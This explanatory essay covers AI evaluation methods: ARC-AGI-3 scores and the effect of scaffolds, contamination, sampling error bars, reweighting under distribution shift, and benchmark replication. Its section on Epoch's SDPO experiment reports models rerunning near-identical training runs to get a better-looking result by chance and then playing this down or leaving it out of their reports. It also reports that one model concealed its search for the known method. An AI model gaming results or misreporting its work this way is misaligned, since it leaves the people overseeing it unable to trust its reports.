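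The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to set a human baseline. About ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. So the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one public game that all 10 players finished and another that only 2 of 14 finished.

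The score measures how efficiently a player learns. If the median successful person completed a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for using fewer actions than *h*. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more because the first is a tutorial. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

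This formula makes low scores hard to interpret, because a model can score below 1% despite some success in every game. For example, a model that completes only the first level of every five-level game, and takes three times as many actions as people do, scores 1/9 × 1/15, or about 0.7%.

### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official result of any leading model, 0.5%. The previous summer, a system built for these games had scored 12.58% in a preview competition with three hidden games. It was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. Much of its score came from its designer's knowledge of the format, which is why the foundation tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official results.

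The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of their play. The models often mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. This did no harm until the next level, which required the real mechanic. The model kept its theory and never recovered.

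Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize runs its official tests in a minimal scaffold (or "harness") called the Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies between moves. Since September, ARC Prize has also reported results from a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives Astra's scores in both setups, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest scores, from December.

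| Model | Minimal scaffold | With reasoning kept and history condensed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

In the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models could finish the games.

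### The scaffold or the model

OpenAI was the first to argue that the scaffold affected the scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official scaffold deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, as it does in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

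Other scaffolds had even larger effects. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% with its own agent system, and Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reported 99.95% with the same model. Neither score is official. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) bases its argument on ARC Prize's own figures. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", but 62.7% in the minimal scaffold with reasoning set to the maximum.

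The foundation had good reason to be wary of scaffolds. It had hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three public games, then tested them on the other games. With a scaffold from a team at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A person who builds a scaffold may put their own solution to part of the test into it, and the result then reflects that person's ability more than the model's.

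Chollet's reply to OpenAI made the same distinction as his 2019 definition. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for this test, as long as ARC Prize reports them clearly along with the cost. The Provider Adapter meets that standard because it improves Astra's memory without giving it any information about the games.

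The figures in the table suggest that the improvement came from the model as well as the scaffold. In the same minimal scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. When both models could keep their reasoning, Sol reached 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra reached 99.9% on the harder hidden ones. Better memory helped both models, but a large difference between them remained.

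An unexpected result from ARC Prize fits this account. In the minimal scaffold, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning setting at "none" but 17.5% at "low". At "none", the model may have done more of its working in its visible reply, which the scaffold keeps, whereas private reasoning is lost after every move. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

These results also cast some doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. ARC Prize had faulted the model for failing to settle on a theory and carry it forward, but a scaffold that deletes private reasoning can make a model lose a sound theory between moves. The scaffold is a less likely explanation for Opus 4.7's false belief about teleporting, because the model retained that belief.

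Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the developers had prepared their models for games of this kind. The individual hidden games were almost certainly new to Astra, apart from the small risk that earlier tests had leaked them. But the format and 25 examples had been public for months, and a developer could have generated thousands of similar games for training. The Decoder notes that Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's jump to 30.2%, and considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. Astra's result is therefore very good evidence of generalisation to games that were new to the model, but weaker evidence of generalisation to games its developer had not prepared it for. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

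### Inventing a method that already exists

Novelty seems to matter more for automated AI research than for any other capability, because research is supposed to produce something new. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes the worry that more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI, and that progress may outpace the ability to assess risks and develop safeguards.

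*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt by Epoch AI to test whether models can invent. The researchers chose SDPO, a recently published training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and looked for models whose training data predated the SDPO paper. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 GPU hours each and no internet access.

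Neither model came close. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol could see. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better-looking result by chance, and played this down or left it out in their reports.

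Before Epoch published, two newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention the method in its report, but it had searched the code it was given for the term "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original result.

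Astra had prior knowledge of the discovery and did not have to invent anything, so its higher score cannot show that it is better at inventing than Sol. But its failure to match the human researchers is more informative than a failure by Sol would be, because it fell short even with that knowledge. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. Their evidence comes from a single method. Epoch will also need a new discovery for each generation of models, because the training data will include the papers that the previous generation was asked to rediscover.

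Even for Sol and Fable 5, SDPO was new only to the models. A model that had fully rediscovered it would have shown that it could reach a result that human researchers could also reach at the time. That would be strong evidence about automated research, but it would fall some way short of showing that the model could find methods human researchers would miss.

However, a model may not need to invent much to speed up AI research. In experiments by the company Prime Intellect, no agent produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients of the winning solutions all resembled published ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's own contribution to research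 probably accounted for most of the acceleration. A model that applies known methods quickly and competently could therefore cross a threshold based on the speed of progress without passing Epoch's test.

### When novelty matters for danger

A harmful skill is still harmful if the model memorised it, as with the memorised attack on the unpatched server. Results used to support a claim about what a model can do now should therefore include familiar items, with a note about how the model probably solved them.

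A model can recall an answer without having the skill being tested. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a contaminated model might repeat a flag that it saw in a published solution. The evaluator can check for this by changing the flag and running the exercise again. If the model returns the old flag, the run gives no evidence about its ability to attack. Retrieving the new flag shows that the model can carry out the attack on that server, whether it worked out the method or remembered it.

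For some threats, it matters most whether the attack is new to the defenders, because they can often patch known flaws but not unknown ones. A model therefore could not meet the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that concerns unknown flaws by memorising attacks, however many it memorised. In other cases, it matters more whether the knowledge is new to the user. Laboratory advice that every trained biologist knows could still give an untrained user the knowledge they were missing.

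The source of a skill also affects which safeguards will work. If a model can describe a dangerous procedure only because it read certain documents, its developer may be able to remove the ability from the next model by leaving those documents out of the training data. If the model can work out the procedure from general science, leaving the documents out will achieve much less. To find out which is the case, an evaluator would have to test a model trained without the documents, and usually only the developer can provide one.

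## Unseen inputs from the same task

One kind of generalisation can be measured without knowing how a model solves problems. It concerns fresh items from the same task. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the quantity of interest is the expected score

μ = E[φ(I, O)],

where I is a new item drawn from the task's distribution Q, O is the model's output and φ is the judge. Q usually contains far more items than anyone could run, so the evaluator draws a sample and takes the average.

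### Why a random sample is enough

Suppose the judge marks each answer right or wrong. The model then has some chance of success on every item in Q, which may be 1 on some items, 0.3 on others and 0 on the rest. The expected score μ is the average of these chances, weighted by how often each item comes up. A random draw picks items with the same weights, so the model's chance of solving a randomly drawn item is μ, and 200 independent draws behave like 200 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability μ.

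This argument doesn't depend on why the model succeeds or fails, just as a pollster who draws names at random from the electoral roll doesn't need to know why people vote as they do.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, states the result as a guarantee that holds for every distribution and every classifier. In a simple version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

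|observed success rate − μ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of items. For 200 items and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 9.6 percentage points. An exact calculation gives a somewhat narrower range. The size of Q does not appear in the formula, so 200 exercises are about as informative about a million possible exercises as about ten thousand. Precision is expensive, however. This formula requires more than 18,000 items to get within one percentage point.

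The guarantee assumes that items are drawn independently, which Langford calls the only assumption in the model that nobody can verify. This assumption fails when items come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP when he treated the questions as independent, and 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping. If the 200 security exercises in the invented example were five flags on each of 40 servers, they might give little more information than 40 independent exercises.

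The developer must also have finalised the model without knowing the test items. The score can still be a fair estimate of μ if the model has memorised some of the exercises in Q. For example, if it has memorised the solutions to a tenth of them, it will have memorised about a tenth of a random sample. Contamination biases the estimate because the model has seen a larger share of the test items than of the rest of Q.

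### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, which is all that some readers of a test score want to know. Generalised accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those, a larger, hypothetical set that statisticians call a superpopulation.

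The average score estimates both quantities, but the error bars have to differ. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from the model's inconsistency between runs. Uncertainty about generalised accuracy also comes from the luck of which items ended up in the test. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n,

where n is the number of items and K the number of attempts at each. V measures how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and W measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same item. For benchmark accuracy, V drops out.

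Miller works through a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 200 items, his formula gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Attempts at each item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

AISI usually runs ten attempts per item, which removes most of the uncertainty about performance on the items in the test. Going from ten attempts to a hundred barely improves the estimate for other items, because repeating an item gives no information about the items that the evaluator left out.

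Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the methods gave similar accuracy figures on GPQA-Diamond but quite different error bars. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In that case, one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but the test doesn't show that it would be better on similar ones.

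The most common method of calculating error bars divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √n. NIST found that this produces valid error bars for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. The mixed model narrowed the error bars for generalised accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data.

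The mixed model also showed differences that are not visible in average scores. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their results varied more between questions. If an evaluator can fund more runs, new questions would therefore help more for the tables, while repeated attempts would help more for the fallacies.

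Despite its name, generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. A high generalised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond is evidence that a model would do well on other written science questions of that type, but not that it could guide someone through a laboratory procedure. *Validity*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, makes the same point about a model that passes 430 of 500 questions. More questions and better estimators improve the estimate for the benchmark's distribution, but they do not help justify the much larger inference to "strong reasoning ability".

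### No successes in 200 exercises

In outcome A of the invented example, the model solved none of the 200 security exercises. If the exercises were independent draws and the model's true success rate were p, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^200. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149, or about 1.5%.

If the true success rate were any higher, the chance of failing every item would be less than 5%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of items. Software that reports a two-sided 95% interval will give 1.8% instead, because that interval splits the 5% equally between errors in each direction.

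The textbook formula for error bars fails here because it estimates the spread from the results, and 200 identical results have no spread, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the formula is also unreliable in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code.

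The evaluator in the example took 20 exercises from each of ten families instead of drawing all 200 from one pool. The 1.5% bound still holds for an equal mix of the ten families, because spreading the sample evenly never makes 200 failures more likely for a given average success rate. It does not hold for each family separately, where 20 failures in 20 attempts give a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

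So 1.5% is an upper limit on the chance that this model, with the same scaffold, time and computation, would solve one more exercise drawn in the same way. It does not limit the chance that the model could break into the company's network, or that it would succeed at least once if it had many targets. At a true rate of 1.5%, a model that tried 100 fresh exercises would have a 78% chance of solving at least one.

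The bound also does not determine how the remaining successes would be distributed across exercises. A model with a 1% success rate could occasionally get lucky on any exercise, or it could always solve one type that makes up 1% of the pool. The second model would be much more useful to an attacker, who could look for targets of that type.

### How test writers choose items

All of these calculations assume randomly drawn items, but test writers rarely sample at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. More than half relied at least partly on targeted sampling, in which the writers define a range of cases and pick items to cover it. Another 12.3% used easily available datasets. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates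 or statistical tests to compare results.

The choice of items can affect the result in unintended ways. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a school mathematics competition that developers often use to test models. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how it would handle similar problems with awkward numbers.

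If a test's questions don't come from a defined pool, it is hard to say what counts as a "similar question". One can still ask how a model would score on new questions made by the same procedure, and several research groups have tried to find out.

### Rebuilding a test by the same recipe

The best-known attempt to rebuild a benchmark's test set predates today's language models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. They returned to the original sources of the images and copied the instructions given to the people who checked the labels. Even so, classifiers' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower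 on the new ImageNet test set.

They split the difference between the old and new scores into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − μ_old) + (μ_old − μ_new) + (μ_new − new score)

Here μ_old and μ_new are a classifier's true accuracies on the two distributions. The first bracket is the effect of years of tuning classifiers on the same test images, the second is the effect of a change in the distribution, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for about one percentage point.

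Later classifiers lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did. If tuning to the old images had caused the drop, they should have lost more, because they had had more opportunity to adapt to those images. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, dropped from 56.5% on the original ImageNet images to 44.0% on the new ones, while the best classifier in the study dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

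The remaining explanation was a difference in distribution. ImageNet's creators had shown each candidate image to several people and kept the images that most of them matched to the label. Recht and colleagues made three new test sets from a single pool of candidates, with different rules for how many people had to agree. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower under the rule meant to match the original, 3.2 points lower under a stricter rule and 2.1 points higher when they took only the images with the most agreement. Average accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points depending on the rule, although all three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website.

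Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Recht's group had measured agreement with about ten people per image, so some ambiguous images got high readings by luck. High readings were more often luck among the new candidates, because these were more ambiguous on average than the original test images. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 people per image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new images that were meant to match them. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, so most of the apparent failure to generalise had come from the new test being harder than the old one.

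Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, applied the idea to language models. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder for humans.

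Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the two sets are "highly similar, but not identically distributed". Human solving times can't rule out a difference in difficulty for models, because items that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. In the NIST study, the difficulty that question writers assigned to GPQA-Diamond questions was only weakly related to their difficulty for models.

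Contamination of GSM8K has since become much more obvious in some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that one recent base model (a model before its final stages of training) could write out 80.1% of the GSM8K test problems and their answers word for word without being given them in the prompt.

Researchers now continuously collect new software engineering problems. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) gathered recent problems and tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both these and older ones. In the same setup, the agent solved 43.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and less than half that share of the new ones. A change of software projects explains little of the gap, since the best agent solved 23.0% of the new problems from SWE-bench's original projects and 18.9% of those from other projects. Memorisation may explain much of it. But the two sets were also built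 differently, because human reviewers had removed unclear or unfair problems from SWE-bench Verified, and the ImageNet experiments show how much such filtering can affect scores.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) reports scores by problem date and marks the models released after 1 March 2025, which helps readers judge whether a model could have trained on the problems. Scores from different months still may not be comparable, because the problems can differ in difficulty.

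### Splitting one pool at random

Recht and colleagues described a cleaner experiment that, as far as they knew, nobody had done for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A test's creators would collect one large pool of items, split it at random and keep one part hidden for years. The two parts would differ only by chance until one was released.

Some recent benchmarks come close to this design. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of questions about Thai law, draws a test set and a validation set from one pool using the same method and holds back the remaining 672 items in case the test set leaks. Across 13 models, scores on the two sets differed by at most 0.16 points on the benchmark's scale, and the rankings were nearly identical. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the abilities of 47 model configurations separately on public and private items. The two sets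 of estimates correlated at about 0.97, and there was no sign that any model did unusually well on the public items.

The results of *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, are harder to interpret. Most models did better on its 500 public items than on its 500 private ones, with gaps from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points. For a model that solves about half the items, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 6 points between random halves of this size. Every model took the same two halves, so if the public items happened to be easier, most models would have done better on them.

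Bad luck explains the differences between developers less convincingly. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 4.8 for Anthropic's, while Kimi K2.5 did slightly better on the private items. The benchmark's creators had only a few models from each developer, so they treat this pattern as a reason to look more closely rather than as evidence of contamination.

A security evaluator could use the same design to give the 1.5% bound a definite meaning. Suppose they write a rule for which exercises qualify, collect 3,000 that do, and choose 200 of those at random. If the model fails all 200, they can conclude with 95% confidence that, with one attempt at each, it would solve on average no more than about 45 of the 3,000. If they had picked 200 exercises that seemed typical, the formula would give the same 1.5%, but a colleague who picked another 200 by slightly different standards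 might see a success rate several times higher.

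## The same task under a changed distribution

A random sample of 200 exercises from a pool of 3,000 shows how a model would do on that pool. The companies the evaluator is concerned about may have a different mix of security flaws. For example, half the pool might concern flaws in web applications, while these companies run few web applications and have many badly configured user accounts. Only the proportions differ, so this is a covariate shift, and the evaluator can often correct for it with arithmetic.

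### Reweighting the results

Let q(z) be the share of type z among the test items, p(z) its share in use, and s(z) the model's success rate on it. The expected score in use is

Σ p(z) s(z) = Σ q(z) w(z) s(z), where w(z) = p(z) / q(z).

The right-hand side is an average over the test results, each weighted by w(z). If a type is three times as common in use as in the test, each of its results counts triple. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits it to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The method assumes that the model's success rate on each type is the same in use as in the test, but it needs no assumption about how the model works.

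Suppose a test is 90% type 1 and 10% type 2, and the proportions in use are the reverse:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test | 90% | 10% |
| Share in use | 10% | 90% |
| Weight | 0.11 | 9 |
| Model's success rate | 80% | 30% |

Suppose a model scores 80% on one kind of input and 30% on another. If the first kind makes up 90% of the test and the second 10%, the model scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% on the test. If those proportions are reversed in use, it would score 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%.

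The reweighted score is right on average, but it is much less precise. If the test has 200 items, only 20 are of type 2, and those 20 determine almost the whole estimate. One more success among them raises it by 4.5 percentage points. The standard error is 9.2 points, compared with 3.2 points for 200 items in the proportions found in use.

The second moment of the weights, which is the average of their squares over the test, measures this loss:

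E[w²] = 0.9 × (0.1/0.9)² + 0.1 × (0.9/0.1)² ≈ 8.1.

Each result lies between 0 and 1, so the variance of a weighted result cannot exceed E[w²]. With no shift, every weight is 1, so E[w²] is also 1. Here E[w²] is roughly 8, so by this bound we need roughly eight times as many items to reach the same precision, and the 200 items are equivalent to about 25 drawn from the target distribution. Statisticians call this equivalent number the effective sample size, and *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) relates it to a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

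A test split evenly between the two types would have given a much more precise estimate. Its weights are 0.2 and 1.8, so E[w²] = 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 1.8² = 1.64, and the standard error with 200 items falls to 4.1 points. The same test would work equally well if 90% of inputs in use turned out to be type 1. An evaluator who doesn't yet know the mix should therefore include a fair number of every type, even those that seem likely to be rare.

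### Types that the test left out

Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every type of item in use must also appear in the test. Suppose that a tenth of the items in use belong to a third type that never appeared in the test. Its weight would be 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined. The evaluator could run a million items of types 1 and 2 and learn both success rates almost exactly, but the model might still solve all of the type 3 items or none of them. The evaluator can therefore only place the score in use within a range of ten percentage points, however large the test sample.

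Ten points may not matter to a customer who cares about the average, but the missing type could include the one technique an intruder needs.

Reweighting also requires the evaluator to know the mix of subjects in actual use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests taking it from usage logs, since many benchmarks give every subject equal weight. Reweighting matters more when the model's results vary between subjects. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 benchmarks and removed items from over-represented subject areas. Overall scores changed substantially on benchmarks where performance varied a lot between areas, and little where it was even.

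For a dangerous capability, there may be no logs. Attackers also choose their targets and will favour the ones on which the model works best. The mix p then depends on the success rates s, so no fixed set of weights is correct. Reporting the success rate for each type separately avoids committing to a mix.

So far, every item has belonged to a clearly labelled type. Real prompts hardly ever repeat, so someone has to decide which ones are alike. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, automated this step for programming problems. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then fitted one statistical model to the prompts of an old benchmark and another to those of a new one. They weighted each old problem by the ratio of its probabilities under the two statistical models. They could then predict a language model's score on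 the new benchmark from its results on the old one, without running it on any of the new problems.

Predicted code-correctness scores were off by 1.1% on average across four CodeLlama models and nine benchmarks. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes overlap, meaning that every prompt that can appear in the new benchmark had some chance of appearing in the old one. In practice, the method also caps extreme weights to stop a few problems from dominating, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it. The CodeLlama models are now obsolete, and prompts with similar wording can differ greatly in difficulty, so the same accuracy is far from assured with current models and harder problems.

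### One test for many settings

An evaluator may want to know how a model would do at many companies, each with its own mix of weaknesses. Wu and colleagues prove how many items this takes. They call each setting an environment, but they mean only a distribution over items. Their results use these symbols:

- P = {p₁, …, p_m} is the set of environments, and m is how many there are.
- ε is the largest error that the evaluator will accept in any of the m estimated scores.
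- δ is the acceptable chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε.
- n is the number of items that the evaluator runs, each scored between 0 and 1.

In the worst case, the environments have nothing in common. Wu and colleagues construct a set in which each environment consists of a single item that appears in no other. The model's success rate on each item is slightly above or below one half, independently of the rest. Determining whether it is above or below takes about 1/ε² attempts per item, and attempts at one item give no information about the others, so any method needs on the order of m/ε² attempts for m environments. Asking only for the model's worst environment doesn't reduce this number, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which one that is.

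The number can be much smaller if the environments overlap. The evaluator then draws all the items from one compromise distribution q and reweights the results separately for each environment. The relevant measure of distance is the χ² divergence, which is the second moment of the weights minus 1:

χ²(p‖q) = E_q[(p/q)²] − 1.

The χ²-radius V(P) is the smallest value that the evaluator can achieve for the worst-served environment by choosing q well:

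V(P) = min over q of the largest χ²(pᵢ‖q).

Wu and colleagues show that a number of items of order

(1 + V(P)) × log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough to estimate all m scores at once. Their method splits the sample into blocks, takes the weighted average in each block and reports the median of these averages, so that a few heavily weighted items cannot distort the result.

The two mixes in the worked example, 90/10 and 10/90, form a set with m = 2. The best compromise is the half-and-half test, which gives a V(P) of 0.64 and the factor 1 + V(P) of 1.64 calculated above. With a thousand mixes of the same two types, the half-and-half test would still keep this factor at or below 2, because no weight could exceed 2. The logarithm would be only 2.7 times as large with δ at 5%. But if ten companies each had only one of the ten exercise families, and each had a different one, the factor would be 10 and the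 evaluator would effectively be running ten separate tests.

These formulas omit constant factors, so they show how the number of items grows but not how many to prepare. For some sets of environments, the logarithm is unavoidable even when V(P) is at most 1. Wu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on V(P) is unavoidable, but only if no item's weight is extremely large. Some such condition seems necessary. Suppose q produces a certain kind of item once in a million draws, but 1% of the items in one environment are of that kind. The χ² divergence is then about 100, which seems to require a hundred times as many items, even though items of this kind can change the score by at most one percentage point.

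To calculate the weights, the evaluator must know beforehand which environments the claim covers and how often each kind of item occurs in each one, but needs to know nothing about the model's internals. Wu and colleagues assume full knowledge of the environments and leave partly known sets for later work. Getting that knowledge is demanding but possible for a product with detailed usage records. For attacks on company networks, it would require a complete count of the weaknesses in those networks, including the ones nobody has discovered.

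### Scores that rise together

When the test lacks a type of input, the evaluator can still consider how models usually behave when their inputs change. Theory offers few guarantees about this. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the example of a spam filter trained on someone's work email, which may treat private messages as spam. They list several proofs that a system may be unable to adapt to a new distribution if it sees only unlabelled examples from it, even when the right answer for each input has not changed.

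*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many image classifiers before and after a shift in distribution, using everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. Classifiers that were more accurate on the original images were generally more accurate on the shifted ones too, whatever their design, size of training set or length of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificially distorted images and for pictures of tissue samples.

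Scores can fall after a shift even when they are strongly correlated with scores before it. Every classifier may lose ten points while the ranking stays the same, which is close to what happened when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test. To predict a new model's score after the shift, an evaluator needs other models' scores on both sets of items, which means marking answers from the new distribution. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids this marking by measuring how often two neural networks give the same answer. On datasets where accuracy before and after the shift was strongly correlated, agreement followed almost the same line as accuracy, so unmarked items from the new distribution were enough to predict accuracy on it. Where the correlation in accuracy was weak, the correlation in agreement was weak too, which gives the evaluator some warning that the prediction may be unreliable.

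The warning does not cover every case. If models rely on a shortcut that works only on the original data, they can agree with one another and all be wrong. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that accuracy predicted from agreement is then systematically too high. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy after the shift can become negative, so that classifiers that do better on familiar data tend to do worse after the shift.

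Language models' scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked much the same on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems as on altered versions of them. Rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, matched less closely until each model had practised on the type of task.

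### Robust to one shift but not to another

If better models do better on almost everything, a high score after one shift may show only that the model is good in general. To find out whether robustness itself carries over from one shift to another, an evaluator has to remove the effect of general ability. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* for the sentence-pair task on which earlier models had learned to look for negations. They kept only the pairs where the second sentence clearly followed from the first or clearly did not, so guessing gives 50%.

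They trained seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, and tested each model on the collection it was trained on and seven others. The table gives results for the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

| Test collection | What is distinctive about it | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
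| SNLI | Same source as the training examples | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General collection | 70.7% | 70.9% |
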